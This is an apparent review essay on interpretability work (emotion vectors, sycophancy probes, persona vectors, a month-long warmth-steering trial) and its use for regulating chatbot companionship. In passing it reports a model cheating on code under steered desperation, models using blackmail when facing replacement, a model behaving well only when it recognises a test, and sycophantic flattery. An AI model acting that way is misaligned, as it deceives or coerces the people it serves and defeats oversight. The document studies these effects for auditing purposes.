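This is an argument for looking inside models, but it bears only indirectly on emotional effects. The evidence comes from a coding task, and Sofroniew and colleagues induced the desperation through artificial steering. Anyone who checked the code could also see the cheating, though not its cause. They did not test for an equivalent in companionship, such as a vector that makes a model discourage users from seeing their friends while its replies sound neutral.

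### Replications on open models

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and did not release its code or stories, so other researchers have rebuilt the method for models whose weights anyone can download. Emotion vectors appear in all these models, but the results of steering with them vary more.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude write 205,200 new stories and ran them through a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B without post-training. He then compared the resulting emotion vectors with human ratings of emotion words. In both Gemma and Claude, the vectors differ most along a direction that corresponds to valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. This direction's correlation with the human ratings was 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. The second direction corresponds to arousal, or how intense an emotion is, with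 correlations of 0.67 in Gemma and 0.66 in Claude. But the arousal result in Gemma held only with the full set of 171 emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. He did not test steering.

His study also shows that a single reading can mislead. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the strongest reading in a collection of ordinary documents fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Random directions did worse, and the emotion vectors usually picked out emotional passages, so the readings are informative when averaged over a stretch of text but are poor evidence about any one word.

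Anthropic asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, tried steering on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. In Llama, the vectors again identified unstated emotions fairly well, with the right one ranking first in 9 of 12 scenarios. But only 3 of the 35 vectors Hong used for steering moved the ratings in the expected direction, and the effects were tiny. "Content" lowered the ratings by 4.6 points, and "hostile" raised them by 0.7.

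According to Hong, positive emotions made Llama reject the unsafe activities on the list so strongly that the average fell. That may be right, since an earlier run with fewer kinds of activity had given the expected result. But the result could also be due to Hong steering a single layer, while Anthropic steered several. Some of the values Hong labels as cosine similarities are greater than 1, which is impossible for a cosine, so the two calculations may also differ in ways the report does not list.

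Another replication, *Gemotions*, repeated Anthropic's blackmail test on a compressed version of Google's Gemma 4 31B. The model plays an email assistant that faces replacement and discovers a manager's affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials, which rose to 72% when researchers strengthened its "desperate" representation and fell to zero when they strengthened "calm". Gemma used blackmail in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with "desperate" and 82% with "calm". These changes go in the same direction as Claude's, but with 100 trials per condition, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

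Of these studies, only *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy, and its results partly conflict with Anthropic's. It steered Llama 3.1 8B along valence and arousal instead of along separate emotions, and measured how often the model chose the user's answer to multiple-choice questions after the user had stated an opinion. On political questions, the model did so 78% of the time. Lowering arousal reduced this to 61%, and raising it increased this to 84%. In Claude, by contrast, strengthening "calm" made the model more sycophantic.

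The two results may be compatible. Calm is both pleasant and quiet, so its vector combines high valence with low arousal. Choosing the same political answer as the user is also a different task from responding to someone who believes they can see the future, and different forms of sycophancy may not all have the same cause. But a regulator could not assume that a finding about "calm" in Claude holds for another company's model.

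Sun and colleagues also propose a more mundane reason why emotional steering works. Words that typically open a refusal, such as "I can't", lie in a different emotional region from words such as "Here" or "Yes", so steering makes one kind of opening more likely, and the rest of the reply follows from it. When they prevented 21 such tokens from changing in probability during a reply, Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26%, while doing the same to 21 random tokens had no effect. They did not run this check on sycophancy. If sycophancy has a similar explanation, "the model became more loving" would be a loose description of a shift towards agreeable first words.

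### Limits of the method

The researchers chose the 171 words before they looked inside the model, and the method produces a vector for any word it is given. They acknowledge that it would also work for hunger or physical soreness. The "loving" vector is the average difference between stories Claude wrote about loving characters and its stories about other characters, so it may include other things the loving stories share. The word list may also omit whatever matters most. For example, it has no entry for a tendency to prolong conversations, which worried OpenAI's Model Behavior team in April 2025.

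The results also depend on how researchers collect the activations. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compared vectors taken while a model was writing emotional text with vectors taken while it was reading such text. The vectors from writing separated the emotions better in all seven comparable cases. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) used only reading for the main comparison of twelve models, because role-play and first-person writing can shift the direction the method finds. According to Hollowell, Jeong's work shows that such choices can reduce the agreement between studies to almost nothing.

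Even an accurate probe may measure something that the model hardly uses. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) took readings for eight emotions from two of Alibaba's small Qwen models. A simple classifier using only these readings could tell positive tweets from negative ones about 90% of the time. The researchers then removed the emotion directions from the models' activations and asked the models themselves to classify the tweets. The two models' accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when random directions of comparable size were removed. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was under one point and could have been due to chance.

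Anthropic's steering experiments go further than a probe because they show that pushing the model along a vector changes its replies. They don't show how much the vector contributes without steering. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that many other representations are involved in the complex behaviours they studied. They also trained a probe to recognise a speaker's lasting emotional state, even when the speaker hid it. The probe did well on test dialogues similar to its training dialogues, but the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little discernible emotional content.

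In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) dispute the term "functional emotions". They argue that human emotions reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, while Claude's vectors only influence what it writes, as any other feature of the context does. In their view, Anthropic has found representations of emotion concepts rather than emotions. Their objection is a useful warning against reading the vectors' labels too literally, but it hardly matters for governance, because a representation of love that makes a model indulge a delusion is a problem whether or not it counts as an emotion.

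A more serious limit here is that the vectors describe the model, not the user. The list of 171 words includes "lonely" and "dependent", but those vectors come from stories about lonely and dependent characters. They might activate when a user writes about being lonely, but they cannot show whether the user has become lonelier, and the Tylenol example shows that readings on a user's own words can differ from the user's mood. The readings mostly reflect the text at hand. They do not track anyone's state over a long conversation, let alone over months, and they could not have distinguished the widower from the student described earlier.

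### What a regulator could do with a reading

A regulator could ask a developer to take the same readings before and after each update and explain any large shift. This would be most useful where ordinary tests are weakest. Sofroniew and colleagues had to run the blackmail test on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version showed signs of recognising the test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. Readings might reveal a change in a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, although none of these studies has shown this for flattery.

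Anthropic also suggests using the probes as monitors, so that a spike in "desperate" or "angry" would trigger closer scrutiny of the reply. A company could look for flattery in the same way, by monitoring "loving" and sending flagged conversations to human reviewers. Reviewers would still have to read the conversations because many flags would be false alarms. A good reply to a bereaved person, for example, should also produce a high reading.

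Readings could also help a company investigate a complaint about flattery. If it had kept the weights and the full text of the conversation, it could compute the readings and rerun the conversation with an emotion vector weakened. If the flattery disappeared, that would be evidence that the vector had contributed to it. It would not show who was responsible, because the training text, the reward signal and the operator's system prompt can all raise the same reading.

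All this requires the company's cooperation. Outsiders can send Claude messages but cannot see its activations, because the company keeps them secret and not because the model is complex. They might not need the weights. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes an experiment in which auditors try to detect lies by four openly released models. At the higher levels of access, the auditor receives the activations from one layer, averaged over the reply and condensed to 256 numbers. A company could share a similar summary without giving away its model, though the regulator would need some way to check that it was genuine. The auditors also had replies already labelled as honest or false, whereas transcripts don't come with comparable labels for emotional dependence.

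A legal limit on "loving" readings would be a mistake. The same reading can accompany an indulgent reply to a delusion and a frank reply to an isolated user, and a developer could comply by making its chatbot cold. Different models also don't share a scale. Sun and colleagues had to steer two Qwen models about seven times as strongly as Llama to get comparable changes in refusals, so a limit that made sense for one company's model might be meaningless for another's.

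## Whether flattery has one cause inside a model

People use the word "sycophancy" for several kinds of behaviour. A chatbot may drop a correct answer when the user objects, call an ordinary essay brilliant, or assure someone that they behaved well in a quarrel when they did not. Researchers call the last of these social sycophancy, and it probably matters most to people who use a chatbot for comfort. If all these behaviours had the same source inside the model, a single probe could detect them and a single vector could reduce them.

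These forms of flattery do not always increase or decrease together. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested whether models abandoned correct answers and measured how often they sided with the user on matters of opinion. A third test, on personal advice, counted how often models validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. The table compares each model before post-training with its final version.

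| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Sides with the user's opinion | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.9% → 42.6% | 71.4% → 91.7% | 41.2% → 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 78.4% → 67.9% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 59.0% → 45.7% | 72.1% → 93.5% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

The figures from before post-training are rough, because models often give malformed answers at that stage. Even so, a developer who tracked only the first test would have thought sycophancy was declining. The forms of sycophancy could still share one cause inside the model, since a single tendency could produce different behavior in different tasks.

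### Testing a probe on another form

A more direct test is to train a probe on one form of sycophancy and see whether it detects another. If it does, the model probably represents the two similarly. Researchers can also steer the model with a vector taken from one form and see whether the other changes.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, did both for facts and opinions. In each conversation, the user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, and a scripted reply corrected the claim or took a more neutral position. The user then objected without argument, using a stock phrase such as "No, that's not true." The model being studied wrote the next reply, which counted as sycophantic if it gave in to the objection. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a person who checked 100 of the labels agreed with 88% of them. For each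 model and each form of sycophancy, the researchers kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations of similar average length.

Each probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
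| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on either factual or opinion sycophancy also worked on the other. In Llama, the probe trained on factual sycophancy did only a little better than guessing on opinion sycophancy. Steering also transferred better in Gemma, where either vector could change either form of sycophancy by more than 60 percentage points. In Llama, the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but the factual vector changed it by only 19.

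The angle between the vectors helps explain the difference. Its cosine is 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. A cosine of 1 would mean the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 would mean they are at right angles. If a reply shifts the activations 10 units along the opinion vector, their component along the factual vector rises by 8.4 units in Gemma and falls by about 1 in Llama.

Although Gemma's representations of sycophancy about facts and about opinions were similar, it gave way on 74% of the facts and 26% of the opinions, counting only replies that clearly gave way or clearly held firm. So an auditor could not infer one rate from the other, even in a model where one probe detects both kinds of sycophancy.

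Wording may also explain some of the probes' success. A simple classifier that used only the words of the replies scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Gemma, almost as high as the probes. In Llama, it scored 0.88 and 0.84. Gemma may use similar phrases when it backs down, whatever the subject, which would help a probe to transfer.

### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) divides the behaviour differently, comparing sycophantic agreement with a user who is wrong, genuine agreement with a user who is right, and praise. In one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and gives the same answer, which is both sycophantic agreement and praise. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody suggested an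 answer. The users in the study introduced themselves as professors, which made praise for a simple subtraction plainly excessive.

The researchers extracted a vector for each behaviour by comparing replies that showed it with replies that did not. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the vectors for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The praise vector stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. The same pattern appeared in four other models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

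Steering Qwen3 30B towards sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 points on average across the layers, while neither of the other two behaviours changed by much more than one point. The behaviours were less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering with the praise vector changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of one other behaviour by 7.9. On harder questions about popular misconceptions, Qwen3 30B agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time, and steering against sycophantic agreement lowered this rate by only 4.5 points.

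Both studies find that a vector for one form of flattery need not control another, but they divide flattery differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguish agreement from praise, while Baez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agreement, one about facts and one about opinions. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both studies, seems to make both distinctions. Gemma 3 treats facts and opinions alike, but it could still represent praise separately.

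Earlier researchers were able to steer "sycophancy" with a single vector because a vector drawn from mixed examples overlaps with each form. If agreement and praise lie at right angles, a vector halfway between them has a cosine of about 0.71 with both, so it changes both. Separate vectors allow finer control. Baez and colleagues could reduce Llama's opinion sycophancy to 14% with one combined vector before its replies deteriorated too much, and to 7% with two vectors.

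If two forms of flattery can be told apart inside a model, that is weak evidence that they have different causes. Baez and colleagues' probes could also tell non-sycophantic replies about facts from those about opinions almost perfectly, so a difference in subject is enough to make replies distinguishable. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma 2 9B personas that agreed out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. Another model that read only the replies classified them correctly 57.8% of the time, whereas Gemma's activations separated the personas perfectly. But the three personas shared one dominant direction in those activations, and removing the directions associated with a persona changed the output by less than 7%.

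*Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up by Vennemeyer and others, takes the more unified view that praise and social sycophancy are the same tendency to flatter and differ mainly in how explicit they are. But this is a claim about how to classify behaviour, and a model could still produce the two by different computations.

Some sycophancy may come from a model's general tendency to accept what it is told, rather than a tendency to flatter. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, identified 1,000 weights in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed to the model giving way to users on facts, and set them to zero. On new questions worded like those used to choose the weights, the model gave way 38% of the time instead of 57%. It also became less willing to accept correct answers from textbooks and experts. They found no consistent evidence that excessive praise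 of a user's work or validation of their feelings relied on the same mechanism.

This need not conflict with Vennemeyer and colleagues' clean split between genuine and sycophantic agreement, because the two studies tested different things. Vennemeyer and colleagues counted agreement as genuine when the model confirmed an answer it could already get right, while Shapira and colleagues tested whether the model would change its answer. Shapira and colleagues' finding matters to developers because a less sycophantic model may just be less likely to change its answers, whoever suggests it. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted a credible source's suggestions only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

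### What a model assumes about the user

Validation of feelings might have a different source, a model's assumption that the user wants reassurance. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) asked models to state such assumptions in two ways. In one, the model gave its three most likely descriptions of the user. In the other, it scored nine statements from 0 to 1, including that the user was right and that they were seeking emotional support, validation or objectivity. For a message about a boyfriend who had deleted all the user's photos, GPT-4o gave 0.85 for emotional support and 0.8 for validation.

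The researchers checked these statements against behaviour. Higher scores for emotional support correlated with more validation in the replies that followed (rank correlation 0.62). However, asking for the assumptions could itself make the next reply more sycophantic, so the question partly influences what it is meant to measure. They also trained probes to predict the scores from Llama's activations, then steered Llama along the directions the probes found. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted support increased validation, while strengthening the assumption that they wanted information or practical help reduced it.

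One prediction failed, because steering the model to assume that the user wanted objectivity made its replies more evasive, perhaps because an objective tone discourages plain advice. Steering also had only weak and noisy effects on factual sycophancy, which is further evidence that validating users' feelings and deferring to them on facts have partly different causes.

The statements deserve limited trust as explanations. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the statements faithfully report internal states, and they acknowledge that the probes may have detected wording that tends to accompany an assumption. The best probes of Llama 3.1 8B used scores written by the larger Llama 3.3 70B, because the smaller model's own scores were too poor. A statement by one model that helps to predict another's activations may reflect the user's message as much as either model's workings.

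These scores could still serve as a warning sign for an outsider who can only send messages to a model. The researchers scored eight long transcripts from six people who had suffered serious psychological harm in delusional conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for assumptions linked to sycophancy rose as the conversations went on, but Llama 3.3 70B's fell.

The study also suggests that the assumptions come from training on conversations between people. When participants read messages that implicitly sought validation, they thought the writer wanted reassurance or empathy in 94% of cases if the message was to another person. When they imagined sending the same messages to an AI, they expected such support in only 58% of cases. A model trained on human conversations may therefore offer more comfort than its users expect.

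### Screening the training data

Ideally, a developer would predict, before training a model, whether the training will make it sycophantic. In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic proposed using persona vectors, which represent character traits such as sycophancy, to do this. To find a vector, they compare the model's activations when a prompt tells it to show a trait with its activations when a prompt tells it to suppress the trait, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains. The main result, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), is that when fine-tuning (additional training) shifts a model further along a trait's vector, the model shows that trait more strongly. The 2025 researchers therefore suggested running the training data through the model first and flagging data with high readings on the vector.

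*Don't Blame The Preferences* uses a version of this method. For each training example x it computes

s(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v

where a(x) is the average activation over the text, μ is the average over all the sampled training data, and v is the sycophancy vector, scaled to length 1. With invented numbers, if a(x) = (5, 3), μ = (4, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. A positive score means that the example lies further towards sycophancy than the average one.

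For all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example conversations rather than replies ranked by preference. They contained many words such as "glad", "pleased" and "fun", so the vector may have partly measured cheerfulness. In the study, a high score counts as suggestive evidence, not proof, that the data makes a model sycophantic.

*Knowingly Wrong* gives a more demanding test of persona vectors, though it covers broader misbehaviour rather than flattery. The researchers trained Qwen3.6 27B on false but harmless answers, then asked it unrelated questions. As the mathematics in the training data became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers, meaning harmful or otherwise concerning ones, rose from 4% to over 60%. The persona vector readings for dishonesty and overconfidence in the training data also rose, as they should if the vectors are useful for screening.

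The screen failed to show which of two kinds of false data would do more damage. The researchers taught the model 12 false claims, both by having it assert them and by describing worlds in which they were true. Bare assertion caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12. The persona vectors detected that the data was false but gave similar readings for both kinds. Like the emotion vectors, persona vectors cover only what somebody has chosen in advance, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out. A screen for sycophancy could therefore miss data that teaches a chatbot to plead with users not to leave.

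Screening also requires text. In some later stages of training, developers supply only prompts and rewards, and the model writes the replies. A screen of example conversations would have missed the reward for users' approval that contributed to ChatGPT's flattering update. OpenAI could have compared the replies that users liked with those they disliked. This comparison might have given some warning, because in *Don't Blame The Preferences* the preferred replies had higher sycophancy readings in all three families.

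Developers can also use a persona vector to prevent a shift by adding it during training so that the weights change less in that direction. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that this only partly suppressed the trait and could also affect whether a model refused harmful requests. For now, persona vectors seem most useful for choosing which data to examine more closely.

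### Monitoring only one form

Suppose an auditor monitors a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B with a probe that detects when it gives in to users on factual questions. The probe would miss much of the chatbot's agreement with users' opinions, and probably most of its praise. The developer could pass the audit by reducing only the factual errors of this kind, while the chatbot kept telling lonely users whatever pleased them. The same kind of probe would detect agreement with opinions much better in Gemma 3, so the auditor would have to test in each model whether the probe also detects other forms of flattery.

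One probe can sometimes detect separate forms of flattery. Baez and colleagues trained a probe on a mixture of facts and opinions, and it scored 0.92 on both in Llama. But the auditor still needs examples of every form that matters, including emotional validation, which neither Baez and colleagues nor Vennemeyer and colleagues covered.

Even within one form of flattery, a probe can fail when users apply a new kind of pressure. Shapira and colleagues trained a probe on cases where users suggested a wrong answer, and it classified similar cases with 99% accuracy. When users instead challenged an answer the model had already given, accuracy fell to 51%, no better than guessing. The probe still ranked replies fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79, but its cut-off was wrong for these cases. An auditor would need labelled examples of the new pressure to reset the cut-off.

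An auditor can avoid much of this trouble by testing what the chatbot writes, with separate tests for facts, opinions, praise and validation. These tests also miss forms of sycophancy that nobody thought to include, but they don't require access to the model's activations. The word-based classifier's results suggest that the text often contains most of the signal anyway. Internal measurements are more clearly useful for fixing sycophancy, because they can show that weakening one form would leave another untouched or make the model less willing to accept a correction.

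## A trial that turned a chatbot's warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how steered replies affected people over a month, whereas the researchers who steered Claude and Llama towards kindness or flattery judged the results by reading the replies. Kirk and colleagues built a vector for what they call relationship-seeking and randomly assigned participants to warmer or colder versions of the same model, so they could attribute differences between the groups to the strength of the vector.

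### A setting from −1 to +1

The model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose weights Meta publishes. Relationship-seeking covers humanlike cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and attempts to build a relationship, such as confiding in the user. The researchers steered the model by multiplying the vector v by a number λ and adding the result to the activations at one intermediate layer. The model is ordinary Llama at λ = 0, very warm and sociable at +1, and cold and formal at −1.

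Anthropic's emotion vectors were averages of activations, but Kirk and colleagues found theirs by training. Three language models wrote the examples, which yielded about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. The training procedure left Llama's weights alone and adjusted only v. With the vector added, the loss for one pair is

L = −ln σ(β(Δw − Δc))

where Δw is the change that the vector makes to the log-probability of the warm reply, Δc is the change for the cold reply, β is 0.1, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A vector that changes nothing has a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it raises the warm reply's log-probability by 5 and lowers the cold reply's by 5, the loss falls to −ln σ(1), or about 0.31. Half the time, at random, the procedure subtracts the vector and favours the cold reply instead, so the same vector learns to work in both directions.

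A system prompt could also have made the model warmer, but users can change a prompted model's manner by asking it to. When simulated users requested a different style midway through a conversation, for example by telling the model to act more like a tool, the prompted models' relationship-seeking scores shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. The steered model's scores shifted by less than 0.25 points.

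In a calibration study, 297 people rated and ranked conversations at λ settings from −1.5 to +1.5. Each equal step up in λ raised their ratings of relationship-seeking by roughly the same amount. The replies stayed coherent between −1 and +1, the range the researchers then used.

The vector also changed how much the model flattered people. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of a friendly manner from the effect of being agreed with.

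### Four weeks of conversation

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census in age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), with about 400 people at each. They also randomly assigned half the participants to emotional and personal topics and half to debates about UK policy. For half the participants, the model had summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the other half it started afresh each day. About 91% of those who began the conversations reached the end, and dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

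In a separate trial, 1,506 people talked to a model once and answered further questions about a month later. This let the researchers compare a month of use with a single conversation, but the comparison is less secure because they did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

The main results compare the two warm settings, +0.5 and +1, with the two cold ones, −0.5 and −1. Most outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

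### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the desire to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep returning to a slot machine that has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over.

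| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | +7.40 | The warm models' advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 | Rose by 1.92 points a week on average, faster with warmer models |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 | Fell by 1.70 points a week on average, faster with warmer models |

The warm models became less engaging by 0.17 points per session, while the cold ones became more engaging by 0.19. At these rates, the gap narrowed by about 7 points between the first and twentieth sessions. Participants did not find the warm models more helpful at any stage.

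People enjoyed the warm models less over time and felt less understood by them, yet were sadder to stop. Their reported intention to seek AI companionship was also 5.83 points higher than that of people who used the cold models. A single conversation had no significant effect on that intention a month later.

The evidence that attachment grew is weaker than the evidence that pleasure faded. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, so it may have been a reaction to that loss more than a steadily growing habit. The extra rise for warmer models was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

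Kirk and colleagues then looked at how each participant's liking and wanting changed over time. Both rose in 45.2% of participants. In 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When they compare warm models used for emotional conversations with cold models used for political ones, the estimate rises to one more person in every 11.

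These people may not have been dependent in the ordinary sense. The classification uses only the direction of the two trends, so it can include someone whose enjoyment fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly, even if their life was not harmed. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 other studies, which argues against using "attachment" and "addiction" loosely. In attachment theory, distress at separation is one of four marks of a bond. The others are wanting to stay close, turning to the other for comfort, and using them as a secure base from which to explore the world. Problematic use involves losing control of a habit, neglecting other priorities for it, or continuing it despite real harm.

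In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) refers to "addiction-like patterns". Gausen works at the UK AI Security Institute, as do several of the trial's researchers. Kirk and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that a larger dose of an addictive substance typically deepens dependence, whereas their warmest model put people off. They think displacement, in which chatbot use takes time from healthier activities, may be a better description.

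### Saying goodbye

To avoid relying entirely on self-reports, the researchers ended the trial by telling participants that the servers would shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Even so, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. Those who said goodbye had also reported much more separation distress, 65.6 points compared with 35.9.

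People may also say goodbye just to be polite. Overall, the warm models did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. The goodbyes support the idea that people grew attached over the month, but they are poor evidence that warmth alone was responsible.

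### Why less warmth can mean more attachment

Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They suggest that heavy displays of emotion or claims of lived experience may repel people who know they are talking to a machine.

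An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that a group's average separation distress is 45 + 4λ − 4λ²:

| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | 37 | 42 | 45 | 46 | 45 |

The warm groups average 45.5 and the cold groups 39.5. This 6-point difference is close to the trial's result, but moving from the ordinary model to λ = 0.5 adds only 1 point. Turning a very warm model down from λ = 1 to 0.5 also adds 1 point, so a regulator who ordered a company to halve its chatbot's warmth would increase users' attachment.

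Comparing warm models with cold ones cannot reveal this bend. For any curve a + bλ + cλ², the difference between the two averages is 1.5b, because the squared term adds the same amount to both. The researchers therefore had to fit curves to all five settings, and with so few settings, the true peak could lie somewhat to either side of 0.5. The published 6.04 points is also the gap between warm models and deliberately cold ones, which is probably larger than the effect of making an ordinary chatbot a little warmer.

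Commercial models may be approaching that peak. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and another model, GPT-4.1, scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 scored about the same as Llama would at λ = 0.28.

This comparison covers only what the models wrote. A commercial model can match steered Llama's score without containing a similar vector, and a single reply to each prompt may not represent how a model behaves after weeks of conversation with one person. The estimate also predates every model released in 2026.

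### Mood and health

Warm models left people in a slightly better mood (by 2.53 points) than cold ones did after emotional conversations, but this benefit shrank over the month. Participants also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the trial, and the researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Warmth had no discernible effect on either score, with estimates of 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

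Those intervals are narrow enough to make a large average benefit or harm unlikely, at least within a month. They do not rule out serious harm to a few people. If a warm reply helped the widower described earlier and harmed the student by the same amount, their average effect would be zero.

The topic of conversation made more difference than the chatbot's warmth. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The political group ended with better emotional health than people who had only one conversation, while the emotional group ended about the same as them. Kirk and colleagues think this suggests a missed opportunity to improve emotional health, not direct harm.

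A trial that compares chatbots with one another can also miss an effect that they all share. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely and saw more people in person, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Yet 84.4% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity. Some described asking other people for help with tasks they would normally give to AI.

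A chatbot might increase loneliness by making it unnecessary to ask a colleague for help, and a cold chatbot might do this just as much as a warm one. If so, this could explain why Kirk and colleagues found little difference between the two, and adjusting the model's warmth would not solve the problem.

A month may also be too short. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey. The analysis corrected for this, but it can't establish cause and effect as a randomised trial can.

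Llama replied in the British trial as a general-purpose assistant with no training in therapy, and other products may do better. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which college students with a companion designed for wellness had better emotional and general wellbeing than students without it. It also cites a study in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen student did.

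### Friends, memory and consciousness

Warmth had one of its largest effects on how people saw the model. On average, participants still regarded it as more of a tool than a friend, but those with warm models placed it 14.48 points closer to "friend". They also rated AI assistants as seeming more conscious, by 11.01 points, and were more inclined to believe that AI actually is conscious, by 4.93 points. A single conversation had no significant effect on that belief, and most people continued to reject it.

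Memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants noticed it, scoring models with memory at 83.6 for remembering past conversations, against 33.0 for those without. It made the model seem slightly more like a friend and more conscious, but had no significant effect on how engaging people found it or on their health. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points more personalised. Limiting what chatbots may remember, as European rules envisage, might therefore do less to prevent attachment than supporters hope, although summaries of 20 short conversations are a modest test of memory.

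### What the setting explains

The trial linked a change inside a model to changes in people. Training found a direction that made warm replies more likely, and the researchers did not need to know how the later layers turned that direction into a joke or a confession. This causal knowledge is already useful to someone deciding whether to release a warmer chatbot. Premise 3 of the argument from opacity, that governing emotional effects requires knowing why the behaviour occurs, looks too strong if it requires more knowledge than the trial provided.

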